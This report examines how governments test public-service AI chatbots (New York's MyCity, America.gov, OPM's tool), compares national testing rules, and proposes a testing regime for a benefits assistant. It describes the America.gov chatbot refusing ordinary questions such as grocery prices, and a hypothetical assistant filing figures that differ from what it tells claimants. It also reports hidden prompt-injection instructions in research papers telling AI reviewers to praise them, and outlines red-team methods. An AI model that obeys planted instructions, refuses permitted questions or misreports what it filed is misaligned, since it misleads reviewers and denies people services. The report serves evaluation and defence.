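The city could have asked each enforcement agency for the rules that businesses break most often, turned them into questions and had the agency's own staff mark the answers. Even a small set would probably have revealed errors. A chatbot that gets 10 per cent of such questions wrong has about a 4 per cent chance (0.9³⁰) of answering 30 independent ones correctly. The reporters' results don't show the real error rate, because the reporters published the answers that mattered most and did not draw a random sample.

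Testers should also ask about each rule in opposite ways, such as "Can I refuse cash?" and "Do I have to accept cash?" In most of the published errors, the chatbot wrongly told users they were allowed to do something. This could mean that it tended to agree with users, or only that reporters asked "Can I?" questions. Asking both versions would have distinguished between these explanations.

Repeating questions would also have exposed inconsistent answers. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord failed to make repairs, and the chatbot said no. The Markup then asked the same question twice in identical words, and both replies were very different from the one the lawyer got. The city may have been changing the chatbot at the time, but a team can rule that out in its own tests by freezing the version.

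Finally, testers could have asked the chatbot what it was suitable for, because a warning on the page is much weaker if the chatbot contradicts it.

These tests would have taken staff a few days and required no knowledge of AI. They might also have led the city to choose a simpler design. Offenhartz reports that Los Angeles used carefully selected content for its chatbots and no large language model. This design restricts the questions a chatbot can answer, but it also leaves less room for made-up answers.

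### America.gov's first two days

President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single entrance to federal services. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's National Design Studio built the site and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok to answer questions with information from about 29,000 government websites.

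Reporters and members of the public immediately asked the America.gov chatbot about politics, and three reports together show how much its answers varied. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) gives the AP's questions and results. Legum (2026) followed the answers through the first day in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, published in a newsletter openly critical of Trump. For *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) compared results with colleagues in other parts of the country on the second day.

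| Time | What people saw | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, early | The chatbot said official sources showed no fraud that changed the 2020 election result. | ABC News |
| During Trump's launch event | It refused "political questions" about the election, Trump's impeachments and his criminal convictions. | ABC News |
| That afternoon | It refused a question about grocery prices that it had answered in the morning. | Legum |
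| That evening | It answered questions of this kind again. | Legum |
| 30 September, about 9.15 am | It refused to say who won in 2020, although a colleague in Arkansas got an answer. | Lotz |
| Late that afternoon | It answered again. | Lotz |

The early answers about the election were accurate, but people who asked the same question could get an answer or a refusal, depending on when and where they asked.

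### What is known about the cause

The refusals are well documented, but their cause is not. Fortune ran an AP report, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026), under a headline that continued "then the White House made the chatbot stop answering". The article itself reports that the answers changed, but doesn't establish who changed them or whether anyone did. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), was more careful and called the cause unclear. It also found that the chatbot was still contradicting Trump about inflation on 30 September.

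David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A question about an election may be so close to the limit of what the model treats as political that chance decides the result. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently. The site can also store an answer for up to two hours, so one person may get an old reply while another gets a new one. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible but said the guardrails might also be steering answers towards the president's views.

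The refusals began during the launch event, as the answers were starting to embarrass the president, which suggests that someone may have changed the system. But chance could produce the same sequence, since few people had asked these questions before that morning. The return of the answers fits both explanations, because someone may have reversed a change or there may never have been one. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. The GSA did not immediately answer questions about the guardrails.

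Users can't tell a political decision from a technical fault without a public log showing when the team changed the models, instructions or guardrails.

### What is known about the testing

News reports of the America.gov launch do not describe a question set, red-team exercise or pilot, though the team may have tested the site privately. Trump said it "took a while" to make the site good enough, which indicates some development work but does not show what the team measured.

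Government Executive (2026) reported that some of the National Design Studio's earlier websites had accessibility problems. When critics raised one set of problems, one team member posted fixes the same day, and another wrote that the problems "shouldn't have slipped through". An official said the team fixes faults very quickly. That is good, but automated accessibility checks take only minutes and could have caught some of these faults before release.

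A consistency test would probably have revealed the varying refusals if they were present before launch. Suppose the chatbot refuses a question 30 per cent of the time. A tester who asks it once will probably miss the problem. If the tester asks it 10 times, the chance of seeing at least one refusal is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. The tester has to turn off stored answers first, because otherwise all 10 replies may be copies of the same one.

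The team would also have needed to decide on the right response. The winner of an election is a matter of official record, but in one refusal the service classed election results as "political commentary". Testers can't pass or fail such a refusal until somebody writes down whether the service should answer the question.

The day after the launch, the doctor and journalist Céline Gounder published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. She asked the chatbot 37 questions and found that it got some right and some wrong. Its answers cite official health agencies, but a chatbot could repeat an agency's page perfectly and still mislead people if the page is wrong or out of date. Testers therefore need to check answers against their sources and have independent experts check whether the sources are right.

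Another federal chatbot had a more cautious start the following week. FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026) describes a tool from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) that answers questions about government staff. People outside the team tested it before release, and one of them later repeated a query and got a better result. The tool shows the database query behind each successful answer, so users with the right skills can check it. OPM released it publicly as a test version and invited people to "try to break it".

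That invitation is easier to defend than New York's, because wrong staffing statistics are less likely to lead someone to break the law. OPM also planned to study the questions the tool couldn't answer. But users will mostly report errors they can recognise, and few people know how many federal employees resigned last year.

### A change under pressure is a new release

When a chatbot embarrasses a government, the quickest fix is often a new instruction or filter that makes it refuse the subject. The chatbot then needs to be tested again, as it does after any change to its instructions or guardrails.

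Suppose a service receives 100,000 questions a day, of which 1,000 are political. A new filter blocks 95 per cent of the political questions and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the others. It stops 950 political questions and 1,980 ordinary ones, so about two-thirds of the questions it blocks are legitimate. Refusing the question about grocery prices may have been a mistake of this kind, because the answer was in official statistics.

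A team can prepare for such a day by keeping a set of questions that the service must always answer. If a new filter wrongly refuses 2 per cent of ordinary questions, a set of 200 varied questions has about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one that it refuses. An automated run would take minutes. The team could also write and test a fixed message for each sensitive subject in advance, with a link to the official page, so that nobody has to improvise instructions during a press conference.

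The team also has to clear any stored answers after the change. If it corrects dangerous advice but leaves the old reply in storage for two hours, some users will keep getting the old advice, and testers who check the service may misjudge whether the correction worked.

Untested changes will matter more once America.gov can act for people. It is due to add applications and enrolment for services such as Medicare in 2027, and Stan reports that Trump's executive order covers most online services with more than 100,000 users a year. In mid-November 2026, Sataua reported in *Airbnb cofounder Joe Gebbia says he fixed a $100 million government problem* that Gebbia, who led the development of America.gov, wanted to modernise 29,000 government websites. A mistaken refusal today sends someone to another page, but in an agent that handles applications, the same mistake could leave a form half finished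 as a deadline passes.

### Documents written for an AI reader

The people who tested MyCity and America.gov wanted to expose faults. Others try to profit from AI without drawing attention to it.

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers by authors from 14 institutions. Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review papers before accepting them, and some reviewers give the work to an AI. The hidden text, often in white or tiny type, was an instruction to any AI reading the paper to review it favourably. One academic defended the practice as a way to catch lazy reviewers who relied on AI.

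These authors responded to the mere possibility that an AI would read their work. Many conferences prohibited reviewers from using AI, so the authors had no published system to study and could not know whether the trick would work. A benefits office that announces it is using AI to read letters would give applicants a much clearer incentive to try it.

The case doesn't show how common the practice was or whether it changed any decisions. The count includes only instructions that somebody found, and a search for obvious phrases will miss subtler ones. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that some job applicants were also hiding instructions to AI in their CVs. Published evidence from grant applications or benefit claims is hard to find, which could mean that the trick is rare there or that few people have looked for it.

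An office can look for hidden text by comparing the text stored in each file, which the AI may read, with the text extracted from a picture of the page, which shows roughly what a person would see. Words that appear only in the stored text are worth checking. This comparison could run alongside a red team's prompt injection tests before release, but it would not catch a visible sentence that the applicant wrote to impress an AI.

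### Who found the faults, and how quickly

| Case | Who exposed the fault | How long it took | What changed | Test that could have found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity | Reporters | Five months after release | Stronger warnings, some better answers, then closure | Questions about common business rules |
| America.gov | Reporters and the public | Hours after release | Answers returned, with no public explanation | Repeated questions, with stored answers turned off |
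| Hidden instructions in papers | Reporters | Unknown | At least one team said it would withdraw its paper | A comparison of the visible text with the text in the file |

How quickly a fault was discovered did not depend on how serious it was. MyCity's advice could have deprived workers of wages or tenants of a home, but the press took five months to report it. America.gov's refusals were less dangerous, but they made the news within hours because reporters had gathered to watch the president launch the site. A team running a less prominent service can't treat months without bad publicity as evidence that its answers are right. It needs to have someone who knows the rules check a random sample of its answers.

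## What governments now require before release

Governments differ in whether they require public bodies to test AI and in how precisely they describe the tests. The United States requires testing but gives few details about how to do it, while Britain has a detailed guide that departments can adapt as they like.

### The American duty to test

The main federal rules are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. It binds federal agencies but creates no rights for the public, so a claimant harmed by an untested system probably couldn't sue based on the memorandum alone.

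The testing duties apply only to high-impact AI. AI that decides benefit claims or detects fraud is presumed high-impact, even if an official oversees it, but an agency can override that presumption in writing. An assistant that only answers questions, as America.gov does now, may fall outside the definition. It would be harder to exclude once people could apply for benefits through it.

Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it and plan for its risks in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". If the supplier won't share the model, the agency has to send the model queries and study the answers, or give the supplier test data to run. The memorandum sets no pass mark, number of tests or types of user, so an agency could comply by using methods like those in NIST's ARIA programme or by asking the system a short list of easy questions.

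The agency must also complete an impact assessment, which compares the AI with the existing process and covers its data, costs and possible effects on people's rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The official must receive the reviewer's comments but does not have to follow them, and the reviewer does not have to repeat any tests.

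If a high-impact system does not meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it, with two exceptions. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them. People should be able to opt out of these pilots "when possible". The memorandum does not define "limited", so it is unclear whether a pilot with more than 10,000 users, like GOV.UK Chat's first, would qualify.

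The previous version, the Biden administration's memorandum of March 2024, was more exact. Agencies had to test AI in conditions as close as possible to real ones and take account of feedback from staff and customers. They were not supposed to use the AI unless the results showed that it would bring its expected benefits and that its risks were under control. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the memorandum to a decade of work on how AI can harm civil rights.

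The Trump administration's version omits those sentences and the duty to notify people harmed by an AI-supported decision. The whole document shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700, so Friedler and Selbst find it hard to tell which cuts were meant to change policy and which only to shorten the text. Either way, an agency that tests only with cooperative, well-informed users now has less reason to think it is breaking the rules.

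### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 deployed systems in its public inventory, and retired four others or moved them back to development.

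Other agencies were less convincing. NASA said its one high-impact system had the right safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The General Services Administration, which runs America.gov, published an inventory that did not sort systems by risk. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among the agencies that had neither posted an update nor answered the reporters.

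Some agencies reclassified their systems instead. The Department of Energy moved two deployed systems out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency moved one. The Brookings Institution's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compares the 2024 and 2025 inventories and finds that agencies downgraded 32 systems and upgraded 8. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

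Many of these downgrades may be correct. One of Energy's two systems, for example, was Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant. But each agency classifies its own systems, and a lower classification removes the duty to test. Agencies therefore have an incentive to downgrade, much as an applicant just above a savings limit has an incentive to get below it. The inventories can't show which downgrades were a response to that incentive.

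Waivers were rare. One of the few, at the Department of Energy, excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. Their rarity is weak evidence of compliance, because an agency that reclassifies a system or leaves its entry blank doesn't need a waiver.

The Brookings Institution found that the entries for more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact systems in the 2025 federal inventories lacked some of the required information. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of the same records, covers all 445 high-impact systems, including those not yet in use. Agencies reported that pre-deployment testing was established for 45 of these and in progress for 82, and gave no answer for the other 318.

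Someone may have tested a system even if its entry is blank, and the tally may omit updates that agencies such as the VA posted around the deadline. The figures are therefore a better measure of how little the public can check than of how much testing took place.

### Detailed tests in Britain and Australia

Boban's cross-government framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, is explicitly "not a checklist or a rigid standard". It has nine modules:

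1. Data and input validation
2. Functionality
3. Bias and fairness
4. Explainability and transparency
5. Robustness and adversarial testing
6. Performance and efficiency
7. Integration with the wider system
8. User acceptance and ethical review
9. Monitoring and improvement after release

Departments choose how much of each module to use, depending on the type of AI and the harm it could cause. A tool that corrects typing errors needs only light checks, while a system that makes legal decisions about people needs exhaustive testing, possibly with an outside audit. The test team then recommends whether to release the system, and the department's governance board decides. The team must fix any ethical or safety problem it finds, or the board must explicitly accept it. The framework doesn't replace existing law, so a department that skipped the fairness module would still have to comply with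 the Equality Act.

Australia's rules are more formal. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) divides its criteria into "required" and "recommended", and covers systems that agencies build or buy. Agencies must meet the required criteria "to meet the standard", but the government's separate AI policy only advises them to apply the standard, so the policy doesn't oblige them to meet even the required criteria.

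Several of the required tests are relevant to the problems in this report. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 27* requires agencies to check that people can oversee and control the system, that its intended audience can understand its output, and that it records who changed it and when. The standard also requires agencies to run acceptance tests with a diverse group of users in realistic conditions, and to release the system in phases.

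The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26* requires agencies to reduce bias in testing and decide what counts as a pass. The accompanying notes recommend keeping test data separate from development data, giving testers some independence from developers, and repeating a test when the AI's answers vary. They also suggest comparing the AI with the existing process, which may be entirely manual. These methods are sensible, but the notes are mandatory only where they say so.

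The standard is weaker on testing against attacks. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28*, agencies must test harmful or incorrect inputs, but red teaming is only recommended. *Statement 29* requires a check for "well-known vulnerabilities" across the whole system. An agency could therefore meet the standard by testing known jailbreaks without trying to find new ones. Regression testing after a change is also only recommended.

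The Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and is mandatory for most central government bodies. It covers AI that interacts directly with the public or materially influences decisions about them. The main duty, set out in the agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, is to finish an assessment and deal with the agreed risks before deployment. Bodies have until 15 December 2026 to start these assessments and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing systems. They must report high-risk systems to the agency and review them at least once a year.

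Early experiments are exempt only if they can't harm anyone, create no new privacy or security risks and don't commit the agency to going ahead. This exemption is narrower than the American one, which can cover a live pilot with real claimants.

### European law and Canadian risk scores

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies as well as public bodies. The Act classifies AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits as "high-risk". The provider, usually the organisation that developed the system, must test it before release against measures and probability thresholds set in advance, so it can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results.

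Providers must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines to include misuse that results from predictable human behaviour. A claimant who enters her take-home pay when the system needs her income before tax seems to fit that definition. High-risk systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their results, and must be designed to help the people overseeing them guard against relying too heavily on those results.

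For most high-risk uses, including benefits, the provider checks its own compliance. Regulators can order it to correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. They can also impose fines, but each country decides whether these apply to public bodies.

The Act has separate rules for testing high-risk systems in real conditions before release. A provider needs a regulator's approval for its test plan and, in most cases, participants' informed consent. It must be able to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. These rules protect participants much better than the American exemption for pilots, but the tests have the usual limits of short pilots with volunteers.

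The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, with a deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities already had. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the first date to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits.

Canada has had a directive on automated decisions since 2019. Friedler and Selbst describe how a department answers a questionnaire about a system's purpose, abilities and risks, and the resulting score puts the system in one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter rules on matters such as peer review, human oversight and staff training. A senior official can approve systems at the two lowest levels, but the third level requires approval from the head of the department, and the fourth from the Treasury Board, which oversees government administration.

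The 2019 directive also required departments to test data for unintended bias before launch. Systems at the second level or above needed a review by a qualified expert, who could come from a university or another public body. This review is more independent than the American one, but an expert can review a system's documents without testing the system.

Friedler and Selbst point out that safeguards can lower the score, so a department can trade one kind of risk against another. They also note that written explanations don't affect the score. Unless somebody checks the answers, a department that knows how the scoring works could choose ones that keep its project at a lower level.

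### The five kinds of test compared

The table shows each set of rules' provisions on attacks, gaming, difficult users, human reviewers and independent testing. The Canadian column describes the 2019 directive.

| | United States | Britain | Australia | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on agencies | Guidance | Binding policy, with a technical standard that agencies should apply | Law | Binding on departments |
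| Adversarial attack | Listed as a risk, with no specific test | One of the nine modules | Known weaknesses required, red teaming recommended | Resistance to attack required | Security risk assessment required |
| Strategic gaming | Manipulation listed as a risk, with no specific test | Tests at and around a rule's limits | Edge cases required, with no test for gaming | Foreseeable misuse assessed, with no test for lawful gaming | Monitoring for unintended outcomes |
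| Confused or non-cooperative users | Usability tests suggested | User acceptance tests recommended | Acceptance tests with diverse users required | Foreseeable misuse assessed | Plain-language notices required |
| Human reviewers | Training and assessment of operators required | Override rates and handover to staff | Tests of human control required, action on over-reliance recommended | Design must help overseers avoid over-reliance | Human decision required at higher levels |
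| Independent testing | Uninvolved official reviews the impact assessment | Outside assessors where applicable | Some independence advised | Mostly self-assessment | Expert review at higher levels |

The entries on gaming are the weakest, because boundary tests check the software, not how applicants will respond to the rule. The British framework discusses "gaming", but in the sense of an AI agent exploiting its own goals, such as when a cleaning robot earns its reward without cleaning.

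The entries on reviewers could also be falsely reassuring. An official may have completed her training and have a working override button, yet still miss most of the AI's errors. The American duty to assess operators is the most promising because an agency could meet it by planting errors for operators to catch, although it could also meet it with a multiple-choice quiz after training.

### Simple rules and adversarial testing

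The British framework includes systems that follow fixed rules, but suggests that "a simple rule-based system might not need elaborate adversarial testing". That is reasonable for attacks on the software, because an instruction to play a character can't make such a program treat £5,300 as less than £5,000. The program still needs ordinary security checks, but testers can try every rule and be almost certain that it works.

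A rule can be easy to game even when software applies it correctly. Suppose a benefit pays £1,200 a year to anyone with savings below £5,000. An applicant with £5,300 knows exactly how much he has to move and what he would gain. If 500 applicants are up to £500 over the limit and a fifth of them move money to qualify, the office makes 100 extra awards, costing £120,000 a year. A test of the software would find no errors, because the software correctly applied the rule to the figures it received.

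A complicated model may be harder to game because applicants don't know which facts matter. The framework's advice could therefore lead a department to test least for gaming where gaming is easiest. The weakness is in the rule, not the software, so elaborate red teaming would be the wrong remedy. An analyst could instead compare the effort or expense of changing each fact with the gain, as for a scoring model, and note which facts the office can check against other records. In this example, the analyst would quickly see that an applicant can get £1,200 by moving £301.

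The office might then check bank records for applicants just below the limit, or reduce the award gradually instead of stopping it at £5,000. If each extra pound of savings cut the award by a pound, an applicant who moved £300 would gain only £300. But people with savings of up to £6,200 would then receive something, so the office would have to compare the cost of those payments with the money saved by reducing gaming.

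Government AI requirements may not cover software that only follows rules written by people. The American memorandum excludes such software, as does the introduction to the EU's AI Act. The Australian standard leaves out automated decision-making and simple scripts, although agencies can choose to apply it to them. Canada's 2019 directive is broader and covers rule-based systems.

These exclusions are reasonable, because without them every spreadsheet formula in government might need an AI assessment. But they also mean that a government may have to test a machine-learning model that replaces a savings limit, though it wouldn't have to test the limit itself, even if people could easily game it.

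The boundary is less clear when an AI reads an applicant's bank statement and passes the total to a simple rule. A hidden instruction in the statement could change the figure before it reaches the rule. The American memorandum covers any function that relies on AI, so an agency could not easily exclude the whole process just because it ends with a simple rule.

### Flexible guidance or binding rules

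Officials have practical reasons for leaving the details of testing to individual agencies. American agencies use AI to find invasive bullfrogs and to estimate which veterans are at risk of suicide. No single test suits both, and Friedler and Selbst argue that OMB could not write separate rules for thousands of uses. Agencies also employ experts in each subject, such as doctors who can judge a medical system.

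The British framework similarly argues for matching tests to the system and its risks, and adds that testing methods will change as AI does. A rule written in 2023 for question-and-answer chatbots might not have covered agents that change records. The Office of Management and Budget also wants to remove "bureaucratic bottlenecks" that delay useful AI. Delay harms people who rely on the existing service if it is slow or makes more mistakes than the AI would.

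Critics reply that agencies may not do the work unless they have to. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American campaign group, told FedScoop that without these measures, some of the riskiest tools would have no real oversight. Anex-Ries also pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, which gave them two years to prepare for the April 2026 deadline.

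The American memoranda suggest that binding rules can survive a change of government. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the Biden memorandum, but his administration's replacement memorandum kept pre-deployment testing, impact assessments and the duty to stop using AI that doesn't comply. Friedler and Selbst think agencies need a document like this to turn broad principles into daily practice. Friedler contributed to the Biden memorandum, so she may be inclined to see its influence as lasting, but the two memoranda do share most of their structure.

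But binding rules do not guarantee careful work. Under the Biden memorandum, the VA reported 145 systems that affected rights or safety and obtained extensions for almost all of them. It assessed the rest thoroughly, warning, for example, that clinicians might rely too much on its suicide-risk model's score and that the model was becoming less accurate. The Department of Justice reported 140 such systems and took no extensions, but it listed the main risks as "None" for every system in use that it had to assess, including ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector known for false alarms.

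The Department of Justice did better than the VA if judged only by deadlines. OMB can easily check whether an agency has filled in a form, but judging the answers takes knowledge of the system. Friedler and Selbst explain that the memoranda concentrate on procedures rather than results partly because OMB needs rules it can check.

More specific rules would make poor answers easier to spot. If an agency had to report how many attacks it tried, how many succeeded and what share of planted errors its staff caught, "None" would no longer be an acceptable answer. An agency could still choose easy attacks or obvious errors, so someone outside the team would need to review the tests and have the power to reject them.

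## What a testing regime for public services would need to include

None of these governments specifically requires a test of how people will game an AI service, and few require tests of the officials who check its output. A full regime would include both. It would start with cheap tests that put nobody at risk, so that a bad system fails before it reaches the public.

Teams will still need some freedom to choose their tests. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until October, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. But a team that chooses all its own tests can leave out the ones it expects to fail, so public services also need a minimum set of tests that every team must run.

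Consider a benefits assistant that answers questions and files claims. It handles 200,000 conversations a year, and the benefit pays £1,200 a year to people with savings below £5,000. All figures for this assistant are illustrative.

### Who will use the service, and what they stand to gain

The office first lists who will deal with the assistant and what each person could gain from it. Caseworkers and welfare advisers should help, because developers may not know which tricks people already use. The list should include staff, since insiders seem to have altered many of Colombia's poverty scores.

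| Person | Likely behaviour | Possible gain | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant who has misunderstood the rule | Gives take-home pay instead of pay before tax | The correct award | Experiment with real users |
| Claimant in a hurry | Sends fragments and leaves halfway | Time | Simulated users, then real ones |
| Applicant just over the savings limit | Moves money, or rewords answers until the claim succeeds | £1,200 a year | Experiment that pays for successful claims |
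| Organised fraudster | Files false claims with a script | £1,200 for each success | Red team |
| Landlord | Hides an instruction in a rent letter | A tenant who can pay | Pairs of documents |
| Caseworker behind on targets | Approves claims without reading them | Time | Planted errors |

The office can decide how much testing to pay for partly by estimating what a fraudster could gain. A trick that works on 50 claims before anyone notices is worth £60,000 a year. A fraudster might spend weeks looking for it, so a red team needs more than an afternoon to search for it too.

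### Setting limits before testing

The office should set its limits before it sees any results. Otherwise, people who want to launch the assistant can decide that whatever it scored is good enough. Under the British framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, teams record their targets at the planning stage, including the maximum acceptable error rate.

Suppose the office allows 1 serious error in 1,000 conversations. It counts an error as serious if the assistant tells an eligible person that she doesn't qualify, files a wrong figure that changes an award, or reveals another claimant's details. At 200,000 conversations a year, that is 200 serious errors, and the office has to judge whether it could find and correct that many. It should also find out how often the existing form leads to serious errors, because a limit far below the current error rate could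 block an assistant that would improve the service.

By the 3/n rule, the office needs about 3,000 independent conversations without a serious error. But conversations with the same tester are not independent, because she tends to phrase things the same way and misunderstand the same rules. If each tester supplies 5 conversations, and the correlation between their results is 0.2, the office has to multiply the total by

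1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8

It therefore needs 5,400 conversations, from 1,080 testers.

Asking each tester for more conversations saves less than one might expect. With 20 conversations each, the office would still need 720 testers, and 14,400 conversations. If m is the number of conversations per tester, the number of testers is

3,000 × (1 + (m − 1) × 0.2) ÷ m = 600 + 2,400/m

so the office can never manage with fewer than 600 people.

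The correction is approximate, because statisticians designed it for estimating averages, not for runs with no failures. A team that sees no serious errors also can't measure how such errors cluster. It could estimate the correlation from minor errors, which are more common, and then try a higher value to be safe. A correlation of 0.4 would raise the requirement to 7,800 conversations.

Allowing no errors at all can fail good systems. An assistant that makes 1 serious error in 10,000 conversations is ten times better than the limit, but has about a 26 per cent chance of making at least one in 3,000 independent trials. The office could instead run about 4,750 conversations and allow one error, which gives the same assurance about the limit and reduces this assistant's chance of failing to about 8 per cent. The office has to choose between these plans beforehand, because adding conversations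 only after an error turns up gives the assistant a second chance that the calculation doesn't include.

Applying the full limit to each language group would require 1,080 testers per group. For smaller groups, such as Welsh speakers, the office might accept a limit of 1 in 200, which would require 216 testers per group, but it should say so publicly.

It also needs limits for other kinds of failure:

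| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Eligible people whom the assistant needlessly refuses to help | 5 in 100 |
| Correct claims, compared with the existing website | At least as many |
| Planted errors that caseworkers catch | At least 60 in 100 |
| False payments obtained by a red team in four weeks | None, with all controls switched on |

### Question sets and simulated users

The team runs a set of questions every night. The set should include clear questions, questions with missing facts, and cases on either side of each limit. Simulated users can then take the assistant through whole claims.

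An assistant that files claims, unlike one that only answers questions, can file something different from what it tells the claimant. It might confirm savings of £4,000 but file £400, so the scoring program should compare the claimant's facts, the assistant's summary and the filed claim.

None of these conversations count towards the 5,400, because AI agents tend to do better with simulated users than with real people. The team also should not use a language model in place of users to measure satisfaction. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated an agent's overall performance higher than people did, by 18 per cent of the rating scale.

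### Red teaming with time to adapt

The red team uses ordinary accounts for its first week. It then gets the assistant's instructions and design documents, because a real attacker may eventually learn what they contain. The developers fix what the red team finds, and the red team spends the remaining time trying to get round the fixes. A single round would mostly test whether the assistant resists attacks the developers had already thought of.

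The benefits office needs to give its red team both special access and ordinary accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI, points out that finding the worst a system could do may require a version without its guardrails. But special treatment would spoil a test of account controls, such as a lock after ten suspicious messages.

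In its chatbot pilot, NIST asked red teamers whether they had changed strategy and whether they had produced harmful results outside the assigned scenario. Both questions are worth copying. A tester trying to obtain a false award may come across somebody else's address, and a form that covers only awards would not record it.

### Experiments with the people who will use it

The 1,080 testers should resemble the people who claim the benefit, including those who use screen readers or speak little English. For a pilot, the office should recruit some of them in person.

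Each tester makes claims for five households, described on cards drawn from a large set so that the same few cases don't recur. Another 400 people, chosen at random from the same pool, use the existing website. This gives the office its 5,400 conversations and a comparison with the current service. The comparison matters because participants in the Oxford medical experiment did no better with a capable model than without one.

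If a tester forgets to mention a savings account and the assistant files the wrong figure, the office should count this as an error, because real claimants will forget things too. The office can record the cause separately to help decide whether the assistant should have asked another question.

Welfare advisers then mark the conversations, and they will miss some errors. If they miss one serious error in five, finding none in 5,400 conversations supports an upper limit of only 1 in 800 on the serious error rate. The office can measure how often advisers miss errors by including conversations with known errors among those they mark.

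A separate experiment, with bonuses for successful claims, would show how far a reason to deceive increases wrongful awards.

### Testing the staff

Caseworkers approve the claims that the assistant files. Suppose the office plants 100 errors among 5,000 claims and the caseworkers catch 60. At that rate, the assistant could file 1 claim in 400 with a serious error, and only 1 claim in 1,000 would be approved with one. But with 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could be as low as about 50 per cent, so a cautious office would allow serious errors in no more than 1 in 500 of the claims the assistant files.

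The office can make this allowance only for filed claims. Bad advice goes straight to the claimant, and no caseworker gets a chance to correct it.

The test should be run every year, since caseworkers may pay less attention once the assistant seems reliable. They should also process some claims without the assistant, to keep the skills they would need in an outage.

### A staged pilot

Real claimants will have problems that nobody put on a card, so the office gives the assistant more freedom in stages:

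1. The assistant drafts claims for 1,000 people. The claimant and a caseworker check each draft before anyone files it.
2. The assistant files claims for 10,000 people, but the office pays nothing until a caseworker has approved the claim.
3. The assistant files for everyone who wants to use it. Caseworkers check a random sample of routine claims and all the unusual ones.

The pilot should randomly select which local offices start first, so that the others provide a comparison. It could also repeat some of the red-team attacks in an office with a backlog and tired staff. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning* (Briggs, Westling and Skeadas) also includes field testing and red teaming in its plan for testing AI where people will use it.

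### A release gate with power to refuse

Before each stage, an official outside the project should decide whether the assistant may continue. That official should see all the results and have the power to refuse. The head of the project should not make the decision, because she may have promised a minister a launch date. A minister might still overrule a refusal, but should have to publish the reasons.

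The official also needs an option between approving and refusing release. Under the British framework, a test team can recommend release with conditions. This is sensible for small faults, but each condition needs a deadline because it is easily forgotten without one. If a condition isn't met in time, the assistant should automatically go back to the previous stage.

The power to refuse also depends on having an alternative. OMB's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* warns agencies about costly dependence on a single supplier. An office that has closed its old claims system and can't move its data to another supplier will find it hard to reject an assistant that fails.

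### Monitoring and stopping

After release, advisers mark a random sample of 500 conversations a week, or 2,000 every four weeks. An assistant exactly at the limit would average 2 serious errors per four-week sample. Suppose the office stops the assistant if it finds 6 or more. If the error rate rises to 5 in 1,000, the office has about a 93 per cent chance of stopping the assistant within the next full four-week period. An assistant exactly at the limit would still have about a 20 per cent chance of being stopped needlessly in a year.

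The office should stop the assistant at once after some failures, such as a payment to an account that an attacker supplied. To detect gaming, it should also count claims that report savings just below £5,000 and repeated claims with small changes.

Staff need to practise shutting the system down. The British framework suggests measuring the average time it takes to disable a system completely. If a script can get 40 false claims an hour past the checks, at £1,200 each, a shutdown that takes six hours could cost £288,000. The office also has to decide what happens to people who are halfway through a claim. It could save their answers, have a caseworker phone them, and treat the day they started as the date of the claim.

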